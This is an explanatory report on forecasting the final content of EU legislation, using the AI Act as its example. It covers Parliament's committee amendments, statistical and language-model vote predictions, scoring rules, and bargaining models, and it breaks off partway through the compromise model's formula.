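# Forecasting the final content of EU AI law from committee amendments and early votes

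## How an EU law is made and how a forecast of its text is scored

The European Union (EU) makes most of its laws through the ordinary legislative procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a bill. The European Parliament, elected by citizens, and the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, each examine the bill, which becomes law only if both approve an identical text. Laws that passed at the earliest stage between 2014 and 2019 took just under 18 months on average, according to the European Parliament's *Handbook on the Ordinary Legislative Procedure* (2020). Meanwhile, the institutions publish drafts, amendments and votes, which anyone who will have to comply with the law can search for signs of what it will say.

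Committee amendments and early votes can mislead forecasters. The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which the EU adopted in 2024, prohibits some uses of artificial intelligence and sets conditions for others according to their risk. In June 2023 Parliament voted for broad prohibitions on biometric systems, which identify or classify people from their faces or other bodily features. Six months later its negotiators struck a deal with the Council that narrowed or dropped several of those prohibitions. How well an amendment or early vote predicts the final text depends a good deal on what still has to happen after it.

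### In Parliament's committees

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU laws. It publishes its proposal and sends it to Parliament, the Council and the national parliaments at the same time. Parliament's later documents are written as changes to this text, so a reader can compare them with it article by article.

In Parliament the bill goes to a committee. One political group supplies the rapporteur, the member who drafts the committee's report and later leads Parliament's side in the negotiation. The other groups may each appoint a shadow rapporteur to follow the bill for them. When several committees share equal responsibility for a bill, they can write one report together. The internal market and civil liberties committees did this for the AI Act, with the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache as rapporteurs, according to the file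 history in the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*.

The rapporteur's draft report gives the first public indication of where Parliament may go. Any member of Parliament may then table further amendments before a deadline, if at least one committee member co-signs. For the AI Act, members tabled more than 3,000, according to a European Commission page on the bill. Amendments are attractive as data because there are so many and each has a date and named authors. But they are also easy to table, and a member can table one to please a constituency, or to have something to give up later, without expecting it to pass.

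Between the deadline and the vote, the rapporteur and the shadow rapporteurs hold informal, closed meetings to reconcile the groups' positions. They often draft compromise amendments, which merge several tabled amendments or replace conflicting ones, and which they may submit after the deadline. If the committee adopts a compromise, it normally does not vote on the amendments that the compromise covers. This complicates any count of successful amendments, because an amendment may never be voted on even though the compromise includes part of its wording.

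The committee votes in public and adopts its report by simple majority. The final vote is a roll call, which records how each member voted, but votes on individual amendments can be by show of hands, with no names recorded. The AI Act's two committees adopted a draft negotiating mandate on 11 May 2023, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* from that day. A mandate is the text an institution adopts as its position before talks with the other institution begin.

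### The two mandates

Most committees open negotiations based on their own report. They announce the decision to the plenary, the full Parliament, and a tenth of its members can demand a vote on it by the end of the next day. Del Monte, in *Understanding trilogue*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, counts 187 committee mandates in the 2019 to 2024 term. Members challenged 20 of them, none successfully. In practice, the committee vote fixes Parliament's position on these files.

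In the same term Parliament adopted 93 mandates by the longer route, in which the plenary itself votes on the amendments. The committee, a political group or a twentieth of the members may propose new amendments at this stage. The plenary then sends the bill back to the committee for negotiation, with the adopted text as the mandate. Parliament took this route for the AI Act on 14 June 2023, according to the vote summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament's first reading stays open after this vote, so its negotiators can still agree on a different text and bring it back to the plenary.

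The Council works on the bill in parallel and says much less in public. A working party of national experts goes through the text, then the member states' ambassadors (Coreper) take up what the experts could not settle, and finally the ministers meet. The ministers often adopt a general approach, which is the Council's agreed position. It needs the support of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, though in practice the ministers hold no formal vote on it. According to the Council's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, a general approach usually comes before Parliament's first-reading position and lets Parliament see where discussions in the Council are heading.

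A general approach is a public document. Dionigi and Koop (2017) found in *Investigation of informal trilogue negotiations since the Lisbon Treaty* that mandates approved by the ambassadors without going to ministers were not made public, but in 2020 the Council committed to publishing its mandates. The positions of individual governments remain harder to see. In an inquiry that began in 2017, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that the Council did not systematically record which states took which positions in its preparatory bodies. Modelling the Council as a bargain among governments therefore requires other sources for what each government wanted.

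### Trilogues and adoption

Once Parliament and the Council have their mandates, their negotiators and the Commission's try to agree on a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. The rapporteur speaks for Parliament, and the country holding the Council's rotating presidency speaks for the governments. Staff settle technical points in separate meetings. Parliament counted 1,185 trilogues on 346 bills in the 2014 to 2019 term, between three and four per bill. It counted 973 in the next term, when Parliament and the Council concluded 415 bills, 118 of them without a trilogue. The average for bills that needed trilogues therefore hardly changed.

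Trilogue negotiators work from a four-column document. The first three columns set out the positions of the Commission, Parliament and the Council on each passage, and the fourth holds the draft compromise, which changes from meeting to meeting. Anyone can reconstruct most of the first three columns from public documents. A forecaster would want the fourth, but the institutions rarely release it while talks continue. In 2015 Emilio De Capitani asked Parliament for the tables of several ongoing negotiations, and Parliament withheld parts of two of them. The EU's General Court ruled in 2018 that an institution must judge each request on its own facts and may refuse only with proper justification. Del Monte reports that these documents are still scattered across databases and that the institutions do not publish them proactively.

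Parliament's rules require its negotiators to report back to the committee after each trilogue, but a 2019 study cited in the same briefing found that they do not always do so and that some reports lack substance. The detailed public record therefore becomes sparse once the mandates are complete, which is when the two institutions' texts are merged into one.

The text changes little once the negotiators have a deal. Coreper confirms it, and Parliament's committee accepts or rejects it in a single vote. Lawyers and linguists normally check the wording in all official languages before the plenary votes, which usually takes eight weeks. Members may in principle still amend the text in plenary, but any amendment would reopen the talks with the Council. The General Court observed in De Capitani that the legislators mostly adopt trilogue agreements without substantial amendment. After the Council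 approves the text adopted in plenary, the presidents of both institutions sign the act and the EU publishes it in its Official Journal. The procedure allows further readings, but in the 2019 to 2024 term 86% of laws passed at first reading and the remaining 14% at an early second reading, where the Council adopts the agreed text first and Parliament approves it afterwards.

The Council of the EU's *Timeline* and a chart by the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank on data protection, supply most of the AI Act's dates. They differ from other pages on the date of the deal, which the Council gives as 9 December 2023 and Parliament's committees, on a page reposted by EU Agenda (2024), give as 8 December. The final round of talks had begun on 6 December.

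| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission publishes its proposal |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its general approach |
| 11 May 2023 | Parliament's two committees vote on their report |
| 14 June 2023 | The plenary adopts Parliament's mandate; the first trilogue takes place the same day |
| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal |
| 2 and 13 February 2024 | Coreper, then Parliament's committees, approve the agreed text |
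| 13 March 2024 | The plenary adopts the Act |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council adopts the Act |
| 12 July 2024 | The Official Journal publishes it |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |

From the general approach to the deal was a year, and from Parliament's mandate to the deal 177 days.

### What a forecast of content is

A forecast of content is a dated answer to a question about a specific provision of the bill, and the question must be one that can be checked against the final text. For instance, on 15 June 2023 someone might have put a 40% chance on the adopted AI Act prohibiting the police, with no exceptions, from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places. (The term means identifying people at a distance, as they pass, by matching their faces or other bodily features to a database.) Anyone can check the answer once the Official Journal publishes the law.

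A forecast's date determines what the forecaster could have known. A forecast about the AI Act from January 2023 could draw on the Commission's proposal, the Council's general approach and the amendments tabled in committee. One from late June could also draw on two votes in Parliament. One from January 2024 could draw on the deal, so it would be of little use. Fixing the date also guards against hindsight when researchers test a method on existing laws, because whoever picks the provisions and words the questions usually knows how things turned out.

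The forecast question also needs careful wording. "Will the Act be strict on biometrics?" can't be answered from the text, because readers will differ over what counts as strict. A yes-or-no question about a named prohibition avoids this problem but loses detail. If a proposed ban becomes a permission with heavy conditions, the answer is "no", just as it would be if the negotiators had dropped the subject. A researcher who wants to keep the difference can place the competing texts on a numerical scale instead, but must then justify each placement.

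Forecasting a law's content is different from forecasting whether it will pass. Most proposals pass. According to the European Parliament's handbook, the Commission made 1,920 proposals under this procedure over the four parliamentary terms from 1999 to 2019, and the legislators adopted 1,746 acts. The ratio, about nine in ten, is rough because some acts were proposed in an earlier term. Still, a forecaster who always predicted passage would have done well without learning anything about what the laws required. Forecasts of content usually assume passage. If a bill fails, a question about its final text has no answer, so the forecaster has to say in advance whether to count it as "no" or exclude it.

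### Baseline forecasts

A forecast gets credit only if it beats a simple rule. The EU procedure produces three competing texts, so the simple rules are to predict that the Commission's, the Council's or Parliament's wording will survive. These rules become available at different times. For the AI Act, a forecaster could apply the Commission rule from April 2021, the Council rule from December 2022 and the Parliament rule from June 2023, or from the committee vote in May 2023 if they assumed that the plenary would follow the committee.

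The choice of provisions can make a rule look more accurate than it is. Long bills contain many passages that neither Parliament nor the Council wants to change, and on these all three rules give the same forecast and are nearly always right. A method may therefore score well on a whole law only because it predicts that uncontested text won't change. A fair test gives a separate score for provisions where the three texts differ. Trilogue negotiators can also agree on wording that appears in none of the three texts, and then all three rules are wrong.

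### Three scores

Mean absolute error suits questions with a numerical scale. The researcher places the most extreme positions on an issue at 0 and 100 and the others in between, then places the final law on the same scale. The error is the distance between forecast and outcome, and the score is the average error over all issues, so a perfect score is 0. Forecasts of 100, 40 and 50 against outcomes of 30, 50 and 60 have errors of 70, 10 and 10, which average 30. If outcomes were spread evenly over the scale, someone who answered 50 every time would average 25, so only a score well below 25 is good evidence that a method works.

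When a law could land at either of two extremes, forecasting the likelier one gives a lower mean absolute error, on average, than forecasting the average outcome. If there is a 60% chance that the law lands at 100 and a 40% chance that it lands at 0, a forecast of 100 misses by 40 on average, while a forecast of 60, the average outcome, misses by 48. A method that predicts averages will therefore look worse on issues that one side wins outright.

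The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, suits yes-or-no questions on which the forecaster states a probability. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability of "yes" and the outcome, coded as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Brier's original formula adds the squares for both answers, which doubles every score, so anyone comparing studies needs to check which version each one used. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance of "yes" is 70% can expect to score 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming to be certain of "yes".

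Cross-entropy, also known as log loss, uses the same probabilities but penalises misplaced confidence much more heavily. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so 80% on the right answer scores 0.22 and 20% scores 1.61. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.69. Giving 1% to the answer that came true scores 4.61, whereas the Brier score for the same forecast is 0.98 and can never exceed 1. Researchers often report cross-entropy for statistical models that predict yes-or-no outcomes because those models are commonly trained by minimising it.

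A forecaster who gave zero probability to what happened receives an infinite cross-entropy. The baseline "Parliament's text survives", taken literally, is a forecast of 100%, so a single miss makes its overall score infinite. The usual fix is to replace the certainty with a frequency. If Parliament's wording has survived in 60% of comparable past cases, the baseline forecasts 60%.

A forecast's score means little without a baseline that reflects how often amendments succeed. If one in ten tabled amendments succeeds, a forecaster who gives every amendment a 10% chance gets a Brier score of 0.09 and a cross-entropy of 0.33. These are much better than the 0.25 and 0.69 from giving every amendment a 50% chance, but the forecaster has not distinguished one amendment from another. A model of committee amendments has to score below 0.09 and 0.33 to show that information about who tabled each amendment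 improves its forecasts.

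## Statistical models of committee amendments and votes

Forecasting a law from committee documents requires predicting which tabled amendments will enter Parliament's position, and then how much of that position will remain after negotiations with the Council. Statisticians have mostly worked on the first problem, because Parliament publishes the amendments its members table and the reports its committees adopt, giving them hundreds of thousands of past cases.

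Table.Media's *AI Regulation* (2022) reported more than 3,300 amendments to the AI Act in Parliament's lead committees. Parltrack, a public database of Parliament's work, lists 491 amendments by one member, the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss, on its page *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2021/0106(COD)*. Some of them change very little. Amendment 310, for example, only adds a reference to an opinion of the European Central Bank. Few readers could judge thousands of amendments one by one, so a natural shortcut is to ask what happened to similar amendments in the past.

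### Amendments as data

Kristof, Grossglauser and Thiran (2020) collected 237,177 amendments from the 2009–2014 and 2014–2019 parliamentary terms for *War of Words*. They split each amendment into edits, which are unbroken runs of words inserted, deleted or replaced. This gave 449,493 edits by 1,214 members on 1,889 files. A file here is one committee's work on one bill, either the lead committee's report or another committee's advisory opinion, so one bill can have several files.

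Two edits conflict if they change the same words. In the copyright bill that Parliament debated in the second of these terms, the Commission's title for Article 13 mentioned online services that give access to "large amounts" of works. Two members wanted to replace "large" with "significant", and three others wanted to cut the end of the title, including that phrase. The committee could accept at most one of these edits, and it chose "significant".

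Parliament does not publish the votes on individual edits, so the researchers had to infer the outcomes. They counted an edit as accepted if it, or one almost identical to it, appeared in the text that the committee adopted. This method takes little effort and works at scale, but it probably undercounts accepted edits on heavily negotiated bills, because it can miss edits that survive in a reworded compromise.

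By this measure, committees accepted 37.7% of edits in the earlier term and 25.7% in the later one. The rate fell because members proposed more edits per file, about 311 compared with 184. Even so, the number of accepted edits per file rose from about 69 to about 80. A forecaster who applied the earlier rate to the later term would have overestimated the average amendment's chance of acceptance.

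The share of edits that committees accept varies far more between files than between parliamentary terms. A committee accepted 97% of the 96 edits to a technical law on transportable pressure equipment, but 9% of the 3,154 edits to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The rate was 2.6% for the lead committees' reports on copyright and on the screening of foreign investment. The AI Act probably belongs with these contested files. Its 3,300 amendments would contain about 6,400 edits, twice as many as for the GDPR, if they matched the 2014 to 2019 average of just under two edits each.

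On such files, a forecaster should expect most tabled edits to fail, but the Commission's text may still change. Nine per cent of the GDPR's edits is more than 280 changes, and a passage with ten rival edits can change even though at most one of them can succeed.

### A contest between edits

The model in *War of Words* treats each disputed passage as a contest with one winner. An edit competes with every other edit to the same words and with the Commission's wording, which wins if the committee accepts none of them. Each member has a strength, and the strengths of an edit's co-authors add up. Each file has a resistance to change, which the researchers call its inertia. For edits A and B on the same words, the probability that the committee accepts A is

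P(A) = exp(a) / [exp(a) + exp(b) + exp(d + c)]

Here *a* and *b* are the combined strengths of each edit's authors, *d* is the file's resistance and *c* is a constant shared by all files. exp(x) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power x. It turns every score into a positive weight, and each option's chance is its share of the total weight. With more than two edits, each additional edit adds its weight to the denominator.

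Suppose, using invented numbers for the copyright example, that the strengths of the two members who proposed "significant" sum to 0.5, those of the three who proposed the cut sum to −0.3, and the file's resistance and the constant sum to 1. The weights are then 1.65, 0.74 and 2.72, which total 5.11. "Significant" has a 32% chance (1.65 divided by 5.11), the cut 15%, and the Commission's wording 53%. Without the proposed cut, "significant" would have a 38% chance.

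The file matters more than the rival here. If the file's resistance rises by 2, the weight of the Commission's wording rises from 2.72 to 20.09. That wording then has an 89% chance of surviving, and the chance of "significant" drops to 7%.

Strength and resistance cannot be observed directly, so the researchers estimated them by finding the values that make the recorded outcomes most probable, with a penalty against extreme values. They left out members and files with ten or fewer edits. The files with the highest estimated resistance from 2014 to 2019 were the reports on investment screening, copyright and energy labels. The three with the lowest were all non-binding advisory opinions.

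This first model ignores the content of an edit, so it treats correcting a typing error and deleting a prohibition alike if the same member proposes both on the same file. It also assumes that a member who is influential on fisheries is equally influential on data protection. *War of Words II* (Kristof, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) addresses both limitations. It adds recorded facts, such as a member's country and political group, the length of an edit, and the committee in charge. It also gives every member and every file a list of 20 numbers, estimated from the data, so that an edit's chances of acceptance rise when its author's list matches the file's. Finally, it includes summaries of the words that each edit inserts and deletes, the text around the edit, and the title of the bill.

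Inserting "should" is estimated to make an edit more likely to be accepted and inserting "must" to make it less likely, presumably because a recommendation is easier to accept than an obligation. Edits to passages that mention fingerprints or terrorists tend to fail, which the researchers attribute to controversy over these topics.

These word lists could mislead if applied to a biometrics law. Inserting "surveillance" predicts rejection and deleting it predicts acceptance, but this may not reflect members' attitudes to cameras. The phrases whose deletion predicts acceptance also include "market surveillance", which in EU law means official checks on products.

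### Familiar files and new ones

The researchers scored their forecasts by cross-entropy, where lower is better. Each contest can have more than two outcomes, so the benchmark of 0.69 for yes-or-no questions does not apply. Their simple baseline sets the probability that the Commission's wording survives to how often it survived against the same number of edits, and divides the remaining probability equally among the edits.

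| Forecast | Random sample of contests, 2014 to 2019 | Files never seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.939 | 0.947 |
| Simple baseline | 0.815 | 0.800 |
| Original model of 2020 | 0.766 | 0.873 |
| Best model of 2021 | 0.632 | 0.759 |

On the random sample, the best model's advantage is large. A forecaster who always gives the true outcome a 44% chance scores about 0.815, and one who always gives it 53% scores about 0.632. The simple baseline is a harder test than the one in the 2020 paper, which compared its model only with a forecast that gives each outcome an equal chance. Much of that model's apparent advantage came from the weak comparison.

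The gain almost disappears on new files. The scores of 0.800 and 0.759 correspond to giving the true outcome a 45% and a 47% chance. The original model does worse than the simple baseline.

The two columns differ in what information the models had about the test files. For the random sample, the researchers held back a tenth of the contests, so most of these came from files with other contests in the training data. The model could use those outcomes to estimate how hard the file was to change and which members were doing well on it. Before a committee votes, no such outcomes are available, because they all become visible together when the committee adopts its text. Only the column for new files therefore measures forecasting. For that column, the researchers ordered the files by date, trained the models on the earlier ones and tested them on the last tenth of contests.

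The model has no estimate of a new file's resistance, so it uses the average of past files. It also has to drop the 20-number lists, which were the most useful single addition for the random sample. It can still use who proposed the edit, what kind of edit it is, the committee in charge and the wording.

This problem is worse for a law on a new subject. The EU had never passed a general law on artificial intelligence, so in 2022 there was no earlier file from which to estimate how the two committees would treat amendments on biometric identification. The test files were new to the model, but many of them probably dealt with subjects on which the EU legislates regularly, so the small gain on them may overstate how much the model could have helped to forecast the AI Act.

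The researchers call the result mixed and offer two explanations. Lawmaking may change over time, as the drop in the acceptance rate suggests, so patterns from older files may be misleading. The test was also harder than real use, because the model had to forecast all the later files at once, whereas a forecaster could update it after each one. Updating might well improve the scores, but the researchers left that for later work.

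Contested laws are also harder to forecast because more members compete over each passage. In most contests in the 2014 to 2019 test data, only one edit competed with the Commission's wording. When four or more edits competed, the original model did worse than the simple baseline, even on familiar files. The best model still beat the baseline, but its errors also generally grew with the number of competing edits. On the GDPR, groups of overlapping edits contained 3.4 edits on average.

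### The rapporteur's advantage

In every version of the model, an edit scores higher if its author is the rapporteur. In the 2020 estimates, the increase is 1.18 in the earlier term and 1.31 in the later one. An increase of 1.31 multiplies the edit's weight by 3.7. If one of the two members who proposed "significant" in the worked example had been the rapporteur, the edit's chance would have been 64% instead of 32%, or 23% instead of 7% on the file with the higher resistance.

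The 2021 model, which uses more characteristics of each edit, gives slightly smaller values of 1.12 and 1.19. In its forecasts for 2014 to 2019, all the recorded facts together reduced cross-entropy by 0.049. The rapporteur's identity alone reduced it by 0.027, and a member's country, political group and gender together reduced it by 0.010. Political group may matter less in these forecasts than in politics because each member's estimated strength already reflects some of the group's success.

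These numbers don't establish that being rapporteur causes success. Rapporteurs hear the other groups' objections and help write the compromises, and a cautious rapporteur may table only amendments that the committee would have accepted from anybody. Kristof and colleagues describe their own estimates as correlations. Both papers cite Rory Costello and Robert Thomson's interviews about laws from 1999 to 2009, which suggest that rapporteurs have real but limited influence.

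A forecaster can use this association without knowing its cause. If committees accept a rapporteur's proposals much more often than other members' proposals, comparing the draft report with the Commission's text is a reasonable first step, particularly on a new subject where the other estimates are weak. But on the most contested files, even a rapporteur's edit may be more likely to fail than succeed.

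### Language models that simulate members' votes

Newer studies use large language models, which can answer questions in the role of a particular person. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, tested this on 27,770 individual decisions by 710 members in 47 prominent votes from 2024. For each decision, they gave a model details including the member's name, age, country, national party and political group. They also gave it the speeches that the groups' representatives had made about the proposal, without the speakers' names. The model then had to vote for or against the proposal, or abstain.

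The best model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, reached a weighted F1 score of 0.793. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines, for each type of vote, the share of the model's predictions that were right and the share of actual votes it found. Predicting the most common vote every time scored 0.666. The model correctly predicted a political group's majority position in 86% of cases, but it almost never predicted an abstention. A smaller model did nearly as well with just the member's name and national party as it did with every detail supplied.

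The 47 votes include the one on the AI Act, for which the model correctly predicted the positions of six of the seven political groups. It missed the far-right Identity and Democracy group, which voted for the Act. A forecaster who assumed that every group would vote in favour would have done equally well, because only the Left group voted against.

The simulation uses speeches from the debate before the vote, when the text had already been settled for three months, so it forecasts whether a group will support a finished law. To forecast the content of Parliament's mandate, it would have to run on the amendments of June 2022 or the committee vote of May 2023, before the groups had given those speeches.

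Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, matched about 22,000 speeches in the European Parliament with how the speaker then voted. OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted 84% of votes correctly from the speech and the topic, while predicting the usual vote of the speaker's group was right 65% of the time. When the researchers gave the model only the topic and the member's gender, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance on a test with equal numbers of votes for and against. They did not give the model the member's group in that experiment, so it probably understates how well votes can be predicted before a speech. Still, most of the model's success came from reading the position a speaker stated shortly before the vote.

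A forecaster who already knew how each group had voted on a proposal would have been right 88% of the time, more often than any of the language models. Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025. Current models would probably do better, but they would still need relevant information to work from. An early forecast is useful if it predicts what the groups will agree on.

*Framework of Voting Prediction of Parliament Members* (Mizrahi, Berkovitz and colleagues, 2025) forecast votes in five national parliaments and predicted whether bills would pass with 82% to 84% accuracy, but its method does not predict their wording. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) used language models to summarise the 104,996 amendments to 347 laws in the *War of Words* data, so that the researchers could match them with lobby groups' position papers. A match may show where an amendment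 came from, but not whether the committee will accept it.

Language models could plausibly improve forecasts of amendments. Even the crude word summaries used in 2021 helped, and a current model can distinguish a typing correction from the deletion of a prohibition. Published work has mostly addressed other tasks. The simulations of political actors listed in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) concern roll-call votes, elections and coalition talks. A test on amendments would need to account for the model's training date, since a model trained after 2024 may reproduce the AI Act's final text from its training data.

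### Which groups get their way

A forecaster can study which political groups usually shape Parliament's position instead of analysing individual amendments. Nicolas Bicchi's *The predictors of party group bargaining success in the European Parliament* (2026) uses interviews to establish what each group wanted on 31 proposals and compares this with the positions that Parliament adopted. The proposals come from the 2019 to 2024 term, when Parliament passed the AI Act.

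He found that mandates tend to follow the median of the grand coalition rather than that of Parliament as a whole. The grand coalition is the customary alliance of the large centre groups, above all the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) and the centre-left Socialists and Democrats. The median is the position of the middle member when members are ordered by their views on an issue.

The median position of a whole parliament can be far from the median of the coalition that settles the text. In a hypothetical parliament of 100 members, positions range from 0 (no restrictions) to 100 (a complete ban). On the right, 25 members want 0, 30 in the centre-right want 40, 10 liberals want 60, 25 in the centre-left want 80 and 10 on the left want 100. The median of all 100 members is 40, but if the three centre groups settle the matter among themselves, the median of their 65 members is 60.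 A forecaster who used the median of all members would then expect a weaker restriction than the one the parliament adopts.

Rapporteurs also benefited their own groups in Bicchi's data. This agrees with the *War of Words* estimates, even though he used interviews and studied a later term. Being rapporteur for a committee that only gives an opinion made little difference. Internally united groups did worse, which Bicchi had not expected. For the AI Act, these findings would have suggested a mandate near the middle of the centre groups' positions, with some tilt towards the rapporteurs' groups (the Socialists and Democrats and the liberal Renew Europe). That forecast is coarse, but someone could have made it as soon as Parliament named the rapporteurs, without reading 3,300 amendments.

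The finding rests on only 31 proposals, so it shows a tendency rather than a precise rule, and it may not hold for newer laws. *The EU is looking more and more like an EPP-led minority government* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that Parliament no longer works through stable majorities of the centre-right and centre-left. Its example is a migration bill on which the EPP and far-right groups together set Parliament's position. The Jacques Delors Institute (2026) sees the same shifting majorities in a November 2025 vote on loosening companies' sustainability duties. For any bill since the 2024 election, a forecaster has to work out which majority will form before estimating its median position.

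### What the committee record leaves out

All these methods aim to predict a document that Parliament produces before the law is adopted, which for the AI Act was the negotiating mandate of June 2023. The *War of Words* models target a slightly earlier document, the committee's text.

Parliament's position may also be a poor guide to what its members expect to get. Bicchi found that groups whose preferences were close to the Council's did worse inside Parliament, and interprets this as a sign that Parliament positions itself strategically for the trilogues. If so, a mandate is partly an opening bid, and even a perfect forecast of it might not predict the final law.

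The data in the 2020 paper by Kristof and colleagues record which edits a committee accepted in its own text, but not what the governments wanted or what Parliament's negotiators later gave up, so they cannot show how many of those edits became law. The paper also reports that 89% of laws in the 2014 to 2019 term passed directly after Parliament's amendments, with no amendments from the Council. This figure does not measure how many committee edits survived, because by that stage Parliament's text is normally the one its negotiators have already agreed with the Council, which can differ a great deal from the committee's report.

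## Bargaining models: predicting a deal from the starting positions

The committee record shows roughly what Parliament will ask for, but forecasting the final law also requires predicting how Parliament and the governments will settle their differences. Political scientists have built formal models of EU bargaining that predict the deal on a disputed point from what the Commission, Parliament and the Council each want.

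*Institutional realism and bargaining models* (Achen 2006) divides political decisions into two stages. The actors first bargain with few rules, and then a formal vote settles whatever remains. Actors who will have more votes in the second stage have more influence in the first. Procedural models concentrate on the formal rules. The Nash bargaining solution and the compromise model predict a settlement that gives every side something, and exchange and challenge models simulate how actors move one another away from their opening positions.

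### Turning a dispute into a line

Suppose an EU bill requires companies to keep certain records. The Council wants them kept for 6 months, the Commission for 12 and Parliament for 24. On a scale from 0 to 100, the Council is at 0, Parliament at 100 and the Commission at 33, a third of the way between them. A forecast on this scale can be converted back into months, so the calculations below use months.

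Few disputes can be measured in a unit like this. Most tests of the models use data from *The European Union Decides* (2006), for which Thomson, Stokman and colleagues interviewed experts, mainly EU and national officials, about 66 proposals from 1999 and 2000. Schneider, Finke and Bailer, in *Bargaining Power in the European Union* (2010), count 162 disputed issues in these data. Only 20 had a true numerical scale, while 33 had just two possible positions. For the other 109, the experts ranked the options and judged the distances between them.

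These judgements can differ from simple arithmetic. *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Mechanisms in the EU Decision Making Process* (Arregui Moreno, 2006) describes a dispute over subsidies for new fishing boats. Most governments wanted owners to scrap 100 tonnes of old boat for every 100 tonnes of new, the Commission wanted 130 and the United Kingdom wanted 150 to 180. By tonnage, the Commission would be between 38 and 60 on the scale, but the expert placed it at 90 because it was politically much closer to the British position than to the existing rule.

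Most models also need each actor's salience, which is how much it cares about the issue compared with other issues. The experts scored salience from 0 to 100, where 50 meant that an actor would argue its case but not use power politics. For the record-keeping dispute, let the Council's salience be 0.8, the Commission's 0.5 and Parliament's 0.6.

The last input is each actor's power, which researchers can ask experts about or calculate from the voting rules. They usually calculate it with the Shapley-Shubik index, which is the share of all possible orders of joining a coalition in which a given actor turns it from losing to winning. If 15 governments and Parliament must all agree, only the last to join makes the coalition winning, and each of the 16 is last in a sixteenth of the orders. Parliament then has about 7% as much power as the governments combined.

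Under qualified majority voting, which the Council now normally uses, the results depend on the method. If a law can pass without the Commission's support, Arregui Moreno gives Parliament 45 and the Commission 0, against 100 for the Council. If the Commission's support is necessary, Parliament and the Commission both get 52. The experts put Parliament at 87 and the Commission at 95. The example uses 0.5 for the Council, 0.3 for Parliament and 0.2 for the Commission, and treats the Council as one actor, whereas the researchers entered each government separately.

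### Procedural models

A procedural model predicts the outcome from the rules on who proposes, who amends and who can block. In a very simple version, the Commission makes one offer, which becomes law if the Council and Parliament both accept it. Each accepts any offer that is at least as close to its own position as the reference point, which is the situation without a law.

If companies would keep no records without the law, the reference point is 0 months. The Council wants 6 months, so it accepts anything up to 12, which is as far from 6 as 0 is. Parliament accepts anything up to 48. The Commission can therefore get the 12 months it prefers.

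If national laws already require 3 months, the Council has less to gain from a deal. It wants 6 months, so it accepts at most 9, which is as far from 6 as 3 is. The Commission wants 12 but can get no closer than 9, so the model predicts 9. Each extra month that national laws already require lowers the forecast by a month, down to 6. If they already required 8 months, the Council would want a shorter period and Parliament a longer one. No change would suit both, so the model would predict 8.

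The treaty doesn't say who makes the decisive offer, and Maaser and Mayer's *Codecision in Context* (2016) shows how much theorists disagree about this. König, Lindberg and colleagues (2007) describe the same split. In a model by Bernard Steunenberg and Antoaneta Dimitrova, the Council's presidency drafts the text and Parliament can only accept or reject it. The Council would then get its preferred 6 months at either reference point, since Parliament prefers 6 to both 0 and 3. If Parliament made the offer, the outcome would be 12 months with a reference point of 0 and 9 with a reference point of 3, the highest figures the Council accepts.

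Theorists usually work backwards from the last formal stage, the conciliation committee, which tries to agree on a joint text after two failed readings. Legislators now agree on a text in trilogues before a bill gets that far. The models could still hold, since negotiators might be settling early because they can foresee how conciliation would end. But both sides can make offers for months in a trilogue, so it is hard to justify assuming that either makes a single final offer.

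### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution in 1950 that does not depend on who makes the offer. It selects the outcome x that maximises the product of the actors' gains over the reference point r:

(gain of actor 1)^p1 × (gain of actor 2)^p2 × (gain of actor 3)^p3

The Nash bargaining solution is the deal x that maximizes the product of the actors' gains, each raised to an exponent equal to that actor's power. An actor's gain is its utility from x minus its utility from r, the outcome without a deal. The exponents make a more powerful actor's gain count for more, though Nash's original version gave everyone the same exponent. If any actor gains nothing, the product is zero, so the solution avoids deals that leave someone no better off.

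Calculating the gains requires an assumption about how much actors dislike being away from their preferred outcome. A common choice is a quadratic loss, where being twice as far away is four times as bad. In the record-keeping dispute with a reference point of 0, the Council's gain from x months is then 6² − (x − 6)². At 6 months, the Council gains 36, the Commission 108 and Parliament 252, and the weighted product is 80.4, the same as at 9 months. At 12 months the product is zero, because the Council is no better off than without a law. The product is highest, at 84.6, at about 7.6 months. With a reference point of 3 months, it is highest at about 6.9 months.

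The predicted deal depends heavily on how each institution's losses grow as the outcome moves away from its position. Maaser and Mayer report that when two equally strong institutions have linear losses, the Nash solution is exactly the position of the one closer to the reference point. With the Council at 6 months and Parliament at 24, linear losses give 6 months and quadratic losses give 7.7. Butler (2004), in *Modeling Compromise at the International Table*, objects that some compromise should be expected in such bargaining.

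Maaser and Mayer prefer a different rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same share of the most it could gain. With linear losses and a reference point of 0, the Council could gain at most 6 and Parliament at most 12. At 8 months each gets two-thirds of its maximum, so the rule predicts 8 months.

### The compromise model

The compromise model is an average of the actors' positions, weighted by power and salience:

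forecast = sum of (power × salience × position) ÷ sum of (power × salience)

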